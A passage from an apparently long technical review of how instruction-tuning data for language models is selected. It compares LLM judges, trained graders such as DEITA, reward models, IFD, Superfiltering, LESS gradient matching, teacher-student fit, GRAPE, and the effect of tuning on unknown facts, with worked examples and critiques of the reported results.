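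The sample grades in the paper suggest that ChatGPT was rating more than accuracy. One Dolly response correctly defines a bicameral legislature as a legislative body with two separate chambers. ChatGPT called it accurate, concise and clear, but gave it 4.0 because it could have included more information or examples, so the filter dropped it. "George Washington", in answer to a question about the first American president, got 5.0. A list of soft drinks that included milkshakes twice got 4.5. ChatGPT gave 2.0 to an empty response and to "Animal: No, it's a vegetable" for a banana, which it misread as calling the banana an animal. Such errors do little harm to a filter when the response is poor anyway, but errors of half a point near the threshold matter more because they determine which good examples stay.

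A threshold can also change the mix of subjects. Of the 718 Alpaca examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, the filter kept only 85, removing 88% of them compared with 82% of the whole set. On one of the four test sets, the smaller filtered model matched or beat the full-Alpaca model on 22 of 29 skills but had no advantage on the other seven, including code generation. Chen and colleagues attribute the code generation result to the missing code examples. The evidence for this is weak, since at the average rate the filter would have kept only about 42 more, and the filtered model scored slightly higher than the full-Alpaca model on HumanEval. Still, no filter of this kind protects the balance of subjects through a score threshold alone.

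Many newer judges grade several qualities separately. For *LuxIT* (2025), a Luxembourgish dataset, GPT-5-mini graded each synthetic pair from 1 to 3 on language, factual accuracy, adherence to the instruction and helpfulness. The developers first compared candidate judges' knowledge of Luxembourgish, a sensible precaution because a model can't reliably grade a language it barely knows. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), an agent inspects the pool and writes a set of weighted criteria for the user's goal, and a judge then scores every example on them. *RubricHub* (2026) has separate criteria for each request. Several models answer the request, a grader scores the answers against the criteria, and the best answer goes into the training set if it passes a threshold. Examples with low grades can also be repaired instead of deleted. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided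 LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses a judge's ratings to find poor pairs, which a model then repairs.

General criteria have their own typical errors. *Introspective X Training* (2026), which used a judge to grade training documents, warns that the same score may mean different things in different subjects. Its criteria probably also led the judge to give well-structured boilerplate high scores for being conventional code rather than good code.

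### Training a smaller grader

A prompted judge is expensive mainly because a large model has to read every example. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found it too expensive to have ChatGPT score their whole pool of about 300,000 examples. It is cheaper to have the judge grade a sample, then train a smaller model to predict its grades. The smaller model reads an instruction, a response or both, and outputs a score. After paying for the sample and the training, the developer can score the whole pool in one inexpensive pass. However, the smaller model tends to learn the judge's mistakes, and it may make new ones on examples unlike those in the sample.

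Liu and colleagues built a selection method called DEITA this way. When ChatGPT scored examples one at a time, it gave most of them similar, high scores, so the researchers had it compare several versions of the same example.

The training data for the complexity scorer started with 2,000 examples from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrote each instruction five times in succession, and each rewrite was supposed to make the task harder, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions in a single prompt. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned to predict this score from the instruction alone. For the quality scorer, the instruction stayed the same and ChatGPT rewrote the response to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. A second LLaMA model learned to predict the quality score from the instruction and response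 together.

Comparing versions side by side spread the scores out. ChatGPT gave four versions of a request for a birthday wish complexity scores of 8, 8, 7 and 8 when it scored them separately, and 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it compared them. But the version that scored 4 mainly replaces plain words with grander ones, such as "canines, felines, avians", which hardly makes the task more difficult. Another example asks only for the title of a book about a political movement. The quality scores rise from 2 to 5 as the answers get longer, although most of the added sentences just praise the book. The scorers probably learned to reward elaborate wording and length, along with complexity and quality.

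DEITA multiplies the two scores:

$$
s(x) = c(x) \times q(x)
$$

where $c$ is complexity and $q$ is quality. An example with scores of 3 and 3 gets 9, while one with 5 and 1 gets only 5, so being very good on one measure doesn't make up for being poor on the other. For a conversation, the method adds up the scores of the separate turns, which favours long conversations.

It then sorts the pool by $s$ and goes through it from the top. To avoid near-duplicates, it turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and adds example $x$ to the selected set $S$ only if

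$$
\max_{x' \in S} \cos\big(e(x), e(x')\big) < 0.9
$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding and the cosine is close to 1 for very similar texts. It stops when the set reaches the planned size. The paper describes this measure as a distance, but with a distance the rule would keep near-copies and reject everything new, so it only makes sense as a similarity.

Liu and colleagues tested each part by choosing 6,000 examples, tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, and scoring the tuned model on MT-Bench. They ran this test on two pools of data. The stronger pool combined ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, and the weaker one combined Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and Flan.

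| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Examples scored | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's separate complexity scores | 50,000 | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| ChatGPT's separate quality scores | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Complexity scorer | 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Quality scorer | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Complexity scorer | Whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Quality scorer | Whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
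| Longest responses | Whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |

Selecting examples by the scores ChatGPT gave each one separately did worse than random selection in all four tests, which seems to conflict with the AlpaGasus result. However, the pools differ, and this test takes a fixed number of top-scoring examples, whereas AlpaGasus keeps every example above a threshold. The trained scorers were clearly better than random in the weaker pool. In the stronger pool, they did no better than random when they had only 50,000 examples to choose from, so much of their advantage there came from being practical to run on the whole pool. Taking the longest responses from the weaker pool did almost as well as using the quality scorer.

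With all its steps, DEITA scored 6.46 on the stronger pool, against 5.84 for random selection. The gap was smaller on AlpacaEval, at 77.1% to 73.9%. With newer base models, 6,000 examples chosen by DEITA beat 10,000 random ones, 6.65 to 5.78 for Llama 2 13B and 7.22 to 5.89 for Mistral 7B. About 3,000 selected examples did as well as the whole pool. Adding more improved results at first, then worsened them.

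GPT-4 scores MT-Bench, so some of this gain may reflect preferences it shares with ChatGPT. The human evidence is weaker. Four colleagues of the researchers compared answers to 100 prompts from LLaMA models trained on DEITA's examples and on random ones. They preferred the DEITA model's answers on 34% of prompts, preferred the random model's on 23% and called the rest ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On four benchmarks with fixed answers, DEITA's average was 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than random selection's, depending on the base model. The largest gain comes mostly from the original LLaMA's MMLU score of 60.6, which is hard to reconcile with the 55.3 that Llama 2 reached using the same method.

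Developers now train such graders on far more labels. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project for Portuguese, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 500,000 interactions that a language model had graded. One version outputs only a score from 1 to 5, and the other also writes a reason. *How2Everything* (2026) used 72,920 GPT-5 annotations to train an 8-billion-parameter judge of how-to instructions. Its human annotators looked for critical failures, a narrower and clearer task than rating overall quality. A ready-made grader can also be enough. *FineInstructions* uses one with 3.8 billion parameters and keeps synthetic pairs that score at least 4 out of 5. That grader also catches badly filled templates and answers with no basis in the source document.

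Some graders score only the prompt. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a judge's comparisons between prompts and reference prompts, which covered clarity, practicality, complexity and novelty. The developers report that the model scored 200 test prompts more accurately than GPT-4. As with DEITA, the labels came from comparisons, which seem to give a judge more information than it has when scoring a single example.

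### Reward models

A reward model, such as the one behind InstructGPT, reads a prompt and a response and outputs only a number. It learns from comparisons that people or models have made between responses to the same prompt. In the usual formulation, the probability that response $a$ is preferred to response $b$ is

$$
P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}
$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are 2 and 0, the probability is about 88%. It is also 88% if they are 102 and 100, since only the difference counts. This is an important weakness for a quality filter. Training teaches the model to compare answers to one prompt, but a filter uses it to compare an answer about cooking with an answer about algebra, and nothing in the formula puts those two numbers on the same scale.

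Scoring takes fairly little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. The preference comparisons needed to train it are expensive, but developers can often reuse an existing reward model.

Reward models and prompted judges often choose different examples. When Meta filtered the largely model-written tuning data described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it counted an example as good if its reward was in the top quarter. It also had a version of Llama 3 rate examples, on a three-point scale for general English and a two-point scale for code, and counted those with the maximum score as good. The two methods disagreed a lot, and Meta kept examples that passed either one, reporting that this gave the best recall, meaning the share of good examples found. But combining two filters this way always finds at least as many good examples as using one alone, and it also lets in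 the bad examples that either one wrongly accepts. The report doesn't show that training on the combined selection produced a better model than training on the examples chosen by either filter alone.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) tested this more directly while training a model that evaluates other models' answers. The paper compared subsets chosen by a reward model with random subsets of the same size, such as 20,000 examples each. The reward model helped a lot on some datasets and much less on others, so the paper used it to filter only some of them.

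*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) scored a medical dataset with reward models, then tuned models on either the 4,000 highest-scoring examples or the 4,000 lowest. The high-scoring sets always produced safer models, but how safe depended on which reward model scored the examples. Without a random set for comparison, we can't tell whether the best examples helped or the worst ones did harm. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that a reward model and a prompted judge ranked responses to 10,000 prompts differently, and that using the reward model's rankings led to better results. That experiment used preference data, so the result may not carry over to instruction tuning.

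### When grades and usefulness differ

Even a grader that judged every response correctly could choose the wrong training set. The five pairs below are invented. The last column is the change in a model's test score after training on 100 more examples like the one shown. I assume these changes can be added together.

| Pair | Judge's score | Complexity × quality | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
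| A. Names the capital of Kenya correctly in one word | 5.0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 |
| B. Explains well, in three paragraphs, why ice floats | 5.0 | 3 × 5 = 15 | +2 |
| C. Almost the same question and answer as B | 5.0 | 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 | 0, if B is in the set |
| D. Gives a short, correct Python function with no explanation | 4.0 | 4 × 3 = 12 | +4 |
| E. Gives a long, fluent travel plan that goes over the stated budget | 4.5 | 5 × 5 = 25 | −1 |

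A threshold of 4.5 keeps A, B, C and E, for a total gain of 1 point. It drops D, the most useful example, because the judge marked it down for lacking an explanation. The high score for A is correct, but the base model can already answer it correctly. E passes because its mistake only shows if someone adds up the costs.

With a budget of three examples, ranking by DEITA's product selects E, B and C, also for a gain of 1. Adding the near-duplicate rule replaces C with D and raises the gain to 5. The best possible choice is A, B and D, for a gain of 6. A random draw of three would include D 60% of the time, so random selection can be hard to beat when the judge scores useful examples too low.

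### How closely graders agree with people

Recent tests often find good agreement between model judges and people. *ELBench* (2026) tested judges on answers to educational requests and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best judge reached 0.83 against human labels, while the human annotators reached 0.86 with each other. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. However, the two differed by an average of 0.55 points on a five-point scale, which is more than the half point that separated kept from rejected pairs in AlpaGasus.

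Agreement also depends on what the judge is rating. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a model's ratings of responses with those of eight experienced mathematics tutors. The rank correlation was 0.79 for how caring a response was but only 0.54 for how useful it was.

Researchers can also overestimate a judge if they test it on the examples they used to write its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted a prompt using DeepSeek and 540 examples that the researchers had labelled themselves. On 108 new examples, DeepSeek's agreement with their labels fell from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.35, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the labels best, but it was too expensive to use on every example.

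Some subjects have a better standard than human opinion. *LASER* (2025) uses separate graders for code and instruction following, and compares their scores with test results that a program can check.

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, tried to correct a judge's errors without human labels. Their method, DS2, assumes that examples with similar embeddings should have the same score. If an example has a 5 and its nearest neighbours have a 2, the 5 is suspect. They used many such groups to estimate how often each judge gives a rating of $j$ to an example whose true score is $i$, then changed the ratings most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly one point, while those of two smaller models were larger and more varied. The assumption about similar embeddings is less reliable for facts, because a correct answer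 and a wrong one may differ by a single word and have almost the same embedding.

They then used each of the three judges to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, and tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. Random selection averaged 57.4 on five benchmarks. Depending on the judge, AlpaGasus-style selection averaged 58.1 to 58.7, and DS2, which also favours unusual examples, averaged 60.2 to 61.4. Without the corrections, DS2 scored 59.2 to 60.7, so the corrections added about a point with two of the judges and less than half a point with Mistral. The paper's version of DEITA scored 56.6 to 59.7, but it used the judges' ordinary ratings instead of scorers trained on ranked variants, so it is not a fair test of the original method.

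### Whether better grades mean better training data

*OpenDataArena* (2025) tested whether grades predicted results across more than 120 tuning datasets and 600 training runs. Grades of the instruction alone were poor predictors. In mathematics, datasets with clearer instructions tended to produce worse models, with a rank correlation of −0.51. Grades of the instruction and response together, such as correctness and completeness, generally correlated positively with performance. Response length had a correlation of 0.81 in mathematics but −0.29 in programming, so a grader that rewards detail might help in one subject and hurt in the other. The datasets also differed in age, size and teacher model, so these correlations can't show the effect of filtering a single pool by the same grades.

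Simple measures can also compete with learned ones within a single dataset. The length ratio that Necula and colleagues favoured did better than an embedding-based score of how well the response matched the prompt. Where grading does work, it may mainly save computation. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used quality grades and task types to select 808,000 examples from two larger mixes. The resulting dataset, TuluTalk, was 27% smaller than SmolTalk, one of those mixes, and a Llama model tuned on it averaged 51.62, compared with 51.38 for one tuned on SmolTalk.

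More accurate grades don't always lead to better models, either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges' grades as rewards in reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority view of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings can separate responses that would get the same true-or-false verdict. A filter faces a similar problem when it has to pick 6,000 examples from a pool where most have the same score, though the study didn't test the judges as filters.

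## Does a good example depend on the model being trained?

A model learns little from a correct answer it would already give, and it may learn little from an excellent answer that is very unlike its own writing. A grader that reads only the text can't account for this, because it gives an example the same score whichever model will train on it. Several methods therefore measure the model being trained, using its loss on each example, the change the example would cause in its weights, or which facts it can already state correctly. These methods usually beat random selection in their designers' experiments. But the model being trained may matter less than their designers assume, because examples chosen with one model often work well for another.

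### How much the instruction helps

The best-known score of this kind is instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Quantity to Quality*. It compares two losses on the same response:

$$
\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}
$$

Here $L(A \mid Q)$ is the model's loss on response $A$ given instruction $Q$, and $L(A)$ is its loss on the response alone. If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, the IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. A request to fix the punctuation in a sentence gets a low score because the instruction contains nearly the whole response. A request for a story gets a high score because thousands of stories would satisfy it, so the instruction does little to help predict the next word. Dividing by $L(A)$ partly removes difficulty that comes from the response itself, such as rare names.

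The method keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict. An instruction should normally make the response easier to predict, so Li and colleagues take such a score as a sign that the two don't belong together. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which uses IFD to choose examples of Verilog, a chip-design language, points out that this limit needs no tuning because it follows from the definition of IFD.

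An example that scores 0.98, just below the limit, is ranked among the best, while one that scores 1.02 is discarded, though the instruction is nearly irrelevant to both. A response that only loosely fits its instruction can therefore rank near the top. Averaging over tokens can also mislead. *T-SHIRT* (2025) shows two examples with almost identical IFD whose scores differ sharply when only selected tokens count.

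Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA 7B for one pass over 1,000 instruction examples drawn from 100 clusters of similar requests. They used this model to score the Alpaca set, then tuned LLaMA on the top 5%. Three people compared the new model's answers with those of the original Alpaca model on 100 requests. By majority vote, the new model won 49, tied 25 and lost 26. The same test with the top 10% of WizardLM, a set of more complex instructions written with ChatGPT's help, gave 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

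The results were weaker on benchmarks with fixed answers. With the Alpaca selection, the average over four of them rose from 50.21 to 52.06, but only because of an 11-point jump on ARC, a set of science questions. The other three fell on average, and MMLU dropped from 41.73 to 36.51. With the WizardLM selection, the average fell slightly. The comparison with random selection relies on ChatGPT as the judge. Models trained on random samples of 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca all did worse than the model trained on the full set, those trained on the IFD selections did better than it, and those trained on the examples with the lowest IFD did worst of all.

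In the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD score, the most common requests are to write or generate a story, and in the bottom 5% they are to rewrite or edit a sentence. So IFD sorts examples by type of task as well as by difficulty for a particular model. Stories and essays also tend to be long. Most words in a long response can be predicted from the earlier ones, so the instruction matters less and the ratio moves toward 1. Some of the gain may therefore come from model judges' known preference for long answers. The high-scoring examples also cluster together in Li and colleagues' plot of Alpaca's instructions by similarity. This fits the warning in *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) that difficulty scores often pick redundant examples from a small part of the pool.

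Papers that use IFD don't all compute the same thing. Han and Huang, among others, divide perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so their version depends on the difference between the two losses:

$$
\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(A \mid Q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(A)} = e^{\,L(A \mid Q) - L(A)}
$$

Under the new definition, losses of 1.2 and 2.0 give 0.45 instead of 0.6, and losses of 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.74 instead of 0.5. The first example is therefore the harder of the two by the original definition but the easier by the new one. Both scores cross 1 at the same point, so the two versions reject the same examples at that threshold, but they can keep quite different ones from the rest.

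### Scoring with a much smaller model

If an example's difficulty depended heavily on the model being trained, a tiny model's scores would poorly predict difficulty for a much larger one. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose data for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On three datasets, the rank correlation between the two models' difficulty scores (the perplexity version) was between 0.68 and 0.80. The overlap between their top 5% was only 24% to 42%, so selecting that share with each model would produce mostly different training sets, even though their rankings of the whole pool were fairly similar.

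The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on several selections of 5% of Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare each result with a model tuned on all of it. When Llama 2's own scores were used to select the data, wins exceeded losses by 30 percentage points. The lead was 13 points with GPT-2's scores, while a random selection trailed by 6. GPT-2's scores therefore gave about half the improvement over random selection that Llama 2's own scores did. When GPT-4 compared the two scored selections directly, Llama 2's won at every size. This is the strongest evidence in this literature for scoring data with the model being trained, although it comes from one pool and one judge.

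The small model scored Alpaca in 8 minutes, compared with 161 for Llama 2 and 120 for ChatGPT grading of the kind AlpaGasus uses. Developers still sometimes choose the slower method of scoring with the model they will tune. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) computes IFD this way so that it measures difficulty for that model. It also argues that complexity and quality scores such as DEITA's distinguish less between examples when the whole pool is one task.

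Most of Superfiltering's gain on Alpaca disappeared on Alpaca-GPT4, where GPT-4 wrote better responses, perhaps because there were fewer bad ones to avoid. The model trained on the selected 5% still did as well as the one trained on the full set. It led by only 1 point according to the judge, and human raters preferred it on 49 requests and the full-set model on 46.

### Gradients and a target task

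IFD doesn't measure whether an example helps with a particular skill, which matters to a developer who wants a model to, say, answer questions in Bengali. LESS, by Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), starts with a handful of examples of the target task and searches a general pool for training examples that would push the model's weights in the same direction as training on those examples would.

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how the loss on an example would change if that weight grew slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way. One plain training step on example $z$ changes the loss on a target example $z'$ by approximately

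$$
\ell(z'; \theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z'; \theta_t) \approx -\eta \,\big\langle \nabla \ell(z; \theta_t),\, \nabla \ell(z'; \theta_t) \big\rangle
$$

where $\theta_t$ is the set of weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size and the angle brackets stand for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up. Take a model with two weights, a step size of 0.01 and a target gradient of (1, 1). A training example with gradient (2, 1) gives a sum of 3 and lowers the target loss by about 0.03. One with gradient (−1, 0.5) gives −0.5 and raises the loss by 0.005.

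This sum favours short responses, because the averaged gradient of a long response tends to be smaller. LESS therefore compares only the directions of the two gradients, using the cosine. It also replaces the training example's gradient with the step that Adam, the usual optimizer for these models, would take. The full score is

$$
\mathrm{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)
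$$

where $\theta_i$ is a copy of the model saved after pass $i$ of a short practice run, $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average step size in that pass, and $\Gamma$ is Adam's step.

The practice run uses a random 5% of the pool for four passes. It uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so cuts each gradient to less than 2% of the model's size. LESS then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by adding its entries with random plus and minus signs, which roughly preserves the comparisons between gradients. For each part of the target task, such as a subject in MMLU, LESS averages the gradients of the target examples. A training example's score is its best match with any of these averages, and the top 5% of examples become the training set. Without the practice run, selections based on the base model's gradients were no better than random.

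Xia and colleagues applied this to about 270,000 examples from Flan, Dolly, Open Assistant and a set of worked reasoning problems, so their pool was mainly older datasets and human-written answers. Besides MMLU, they tested on TydiQA, which has reading questions in nine languages, and BBH, which has hard reasoning tasks.

| Base model | Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
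| | LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| | Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Random 5% | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| | LESS 5% | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| | Full pool | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| | LESS 5% | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| | Full pool | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full pool in five. It had an advantage over random selection because it chose data using examples of each test. But methods that matched the same examples by their words or by the model's internal representations did clearly worse than LESS with Llama 2 7B, and some did worse than random. For a Bengali reading question, those methods picked other Bengali examples, from tasks such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English question with a passage to read.

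Xia and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 13B and Mistral on examples that Llama 2 7B had selected. In six comparisons, models trained on these examples did better than models trained on their own selections in three, worse in two and the same in one. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, which couldn't do the tasks itself, selected useful data for larger Pythia models. So LESS seems to find examples that suit the task, and it seems to matter little which model is trained on them.

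Computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) count computing a gradient as about the same amount of computation as running the model on an example three times. With four saved copies of the model, that makes 12 runs per example, the same as training on the whole pool for four passes. So LESS doesn't save computation for a developer with one target task. It is worthwhile when the selected data give a better model or when the developer reuses the stored gradients for many tasks, since each new selection takes under a minute.

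The score also treats the effects of examples as additive, so two copies of a useful example both rank highly even though the second adds little. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps a separate score for every pair of training and target examples so that a later step can account for this overlap. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reduces the computation by swapping the roles of the training pool and the target examples. Because the product of two gradients is the same in either order, one can train briefly on the target examples and see which examples in the pool the model then predicts better. This requires only losses, not a gradient for each example.

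### Whether the teacher suits the student

For synthetic data, a developer also has to choose a teacher model to write the responses. Xu and colleagues found that smaller teachers did better than larger ones in families besides Llama 3.1. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every student, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did better than the 32-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to giving primary school pupils a good university textbook. Students also tended to do relatively well with teachers from their own family.

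But Qwen2.5's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was one of the two best teachers overall, so size alone doesn't make a teacher worse. The judge's scoring, rather than fit, may also explain part of the pattern. In one comparison of seven teachers, GPT-4 was by far the worst, with an average score of 5.7 against 16.2 for Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's shorter responses produced a student whose answers the judge scored lower.

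Xu and colleagues tried to predict a teacher's usefulness without training anything. Their compatibility-adjusted reward divides the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's responses, $r$, by a penalty that grows with the student's average loss on them, $L$:

$$
\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}
$$

They set $\beta$ to 3, so a teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 1 scores 2.5 and ranks above a teacher with a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.5, which scores 2.2. Over the five students, the rank correlation between this score and the students' actual results averaged 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the reward alone and 0.43 for the student's perplexity alone. Most of the difference between 0.89 and 0.87 came from one student. These results are much stronger evidence for checking how good the responses are than for checking how well they fit the student.

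Later evidence is mixed. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), small Qwen3 models learned more from summaries by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 than from summaries by GPT-5-mini or legal experts. Ranking the three sources by student perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by results, but with only three sources this would happen by chance one time in six. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a stronger teacher gave worse results in pretraining but better results in the later stage that includes instruction tuning. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) and *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) both report that a teacher's own ability is a poor guide to its value as a teacher on reasoning tasks, but neither offers a simple rule based on size or family instead.

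### Keeping the most probable response

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea of fit to single responses. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the untuned student assigns the highest probability. Many public datasets reuse the same instructions, so the alternatives often exist already, and scoring each response takes only one forward pass through the student. The paper's formula uses the probability of the whole response, which falls with every added token, so it will favour short responses unless the calculation corrects for length.

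For their most realistic test, they combined data from two open projects, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, and kept 350,400 instructions that had at least two different responses. These responses came from the projects' tuning sets and from the preferred responses in their preference data. Every row below except the last uses the same instructions with one response each. Each figure is the average of six scores covering open requests, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

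| Response to each instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| From the tuning set only | 30.5 | 24.9 | 43.4 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All responses, 1.03 million pairs | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

(The paper's table labels the first row "Highest", apparently by mistake, since the text describes it as the lowest-probability control.)

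This is a properly matched random baseline, and GRAPE beat it by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Two of the six scores come from versions of AlpacaEval, but for Llama the mathematics and programming scores also rose, by 4.2 and 6.1 points. However, responses from the tuning set alone did worse than randomly chosen ones, which suggests that the responses from the preference data were better. If GRAPE chose those more often, some of its gain comes from better sources and has little to do with the student.

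Another experiment partly deals with this by using a single teacher. Qwen2.5 72B wrote ten responses to each instruction, and Mistral 7B trained on the ones to which it assigned the highest probability. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 33.1%, compared with 24.3% for a model trained on an existing set of responses by the same teacher. Correcting for answer length narrowed the gap to 28.1% against 25.8%. Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a reward model selected the responses. The student's average score was 13.9 when it trained on the best of five responses from one teacher, 13.8 with a single random response and 12.0 with the worst of the five, so nearly all the benefit came from avoiding the worst response.

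Training one model on data selected with another, as in the LESS experiments, would show how much GRAPE depends on the model being trained. If Llama learned just as well from the responses to which Mistral assigns the highest probability, GRAPE would be selecting ordinary, clearly written text that suits any model. GRAPE's main experiments don't include that comparison.

Training data can fit a model too closely. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 on mathematics and programming, compared with 36.8 when it trained on the original solutions, and Mistral averaged 28.4, compared with 32.7. They attribute the lower scores to the lack of variety in the self-written solutions. Xu and colleagues found the opposite with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which did better with responses from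 its own official tuned version than with any other teacher's. The official version had been through Google's own tuning, so its responses probably contained more for the base model to learn than those of a copy tuned on a single dataset.

### Facts the model does not know

A response can be improbable because its style is unfamiliar or because it states a fact the student never learned. Training on unfamiliar facts is risky because the model might learn to make claims it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company.

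They asked the base model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and sorted the questions into four groups by how often it was right. The model's most probable answer was always right for questions in the first group and sometimes right for those in the second. The model answered questions in the third group correctly only when sampling less probable answers, and it never answered those in the fourth correctly. The fourth group, the unknown facts, made up 36% of the questions. The researchers then tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different mixtures and tested it on new questions.

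The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, most of the unknown facts hadn't sunk in, and removing them beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned them all and answered other questions less accurately. A simple equation describes the results well:

$$
\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u
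$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned everything should score about 36.4%. Scores also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from earlier work, in which newly learned names become more probable even in contexts where they don't belong.

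The next table gives the accuracy when the whole training set came from one group.

| Facts in the training set | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Right only when sampling | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 |

Facts the model half knew were the most useful, ahead of those it knew perfectly. This is the clearest case of an example's value depending on the model being trained, since the groups are defined by what this model knows. But the natural mixture, in effect a random sample of the pool, did just as well as the best group when training stopped at a sensible point. Filtering by knowledge mainly helps when training runs too long.

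Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". When half the questions in the set were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and extra training no longer reduced it. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share it got right overall fell to about 36%. That tradeoff may be worth making in medicine but not in a quiz. These results all come from one model and very short answers, and it is hard to sort the many claims in a long response into known and unknown.

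### Hard examples or probable ones

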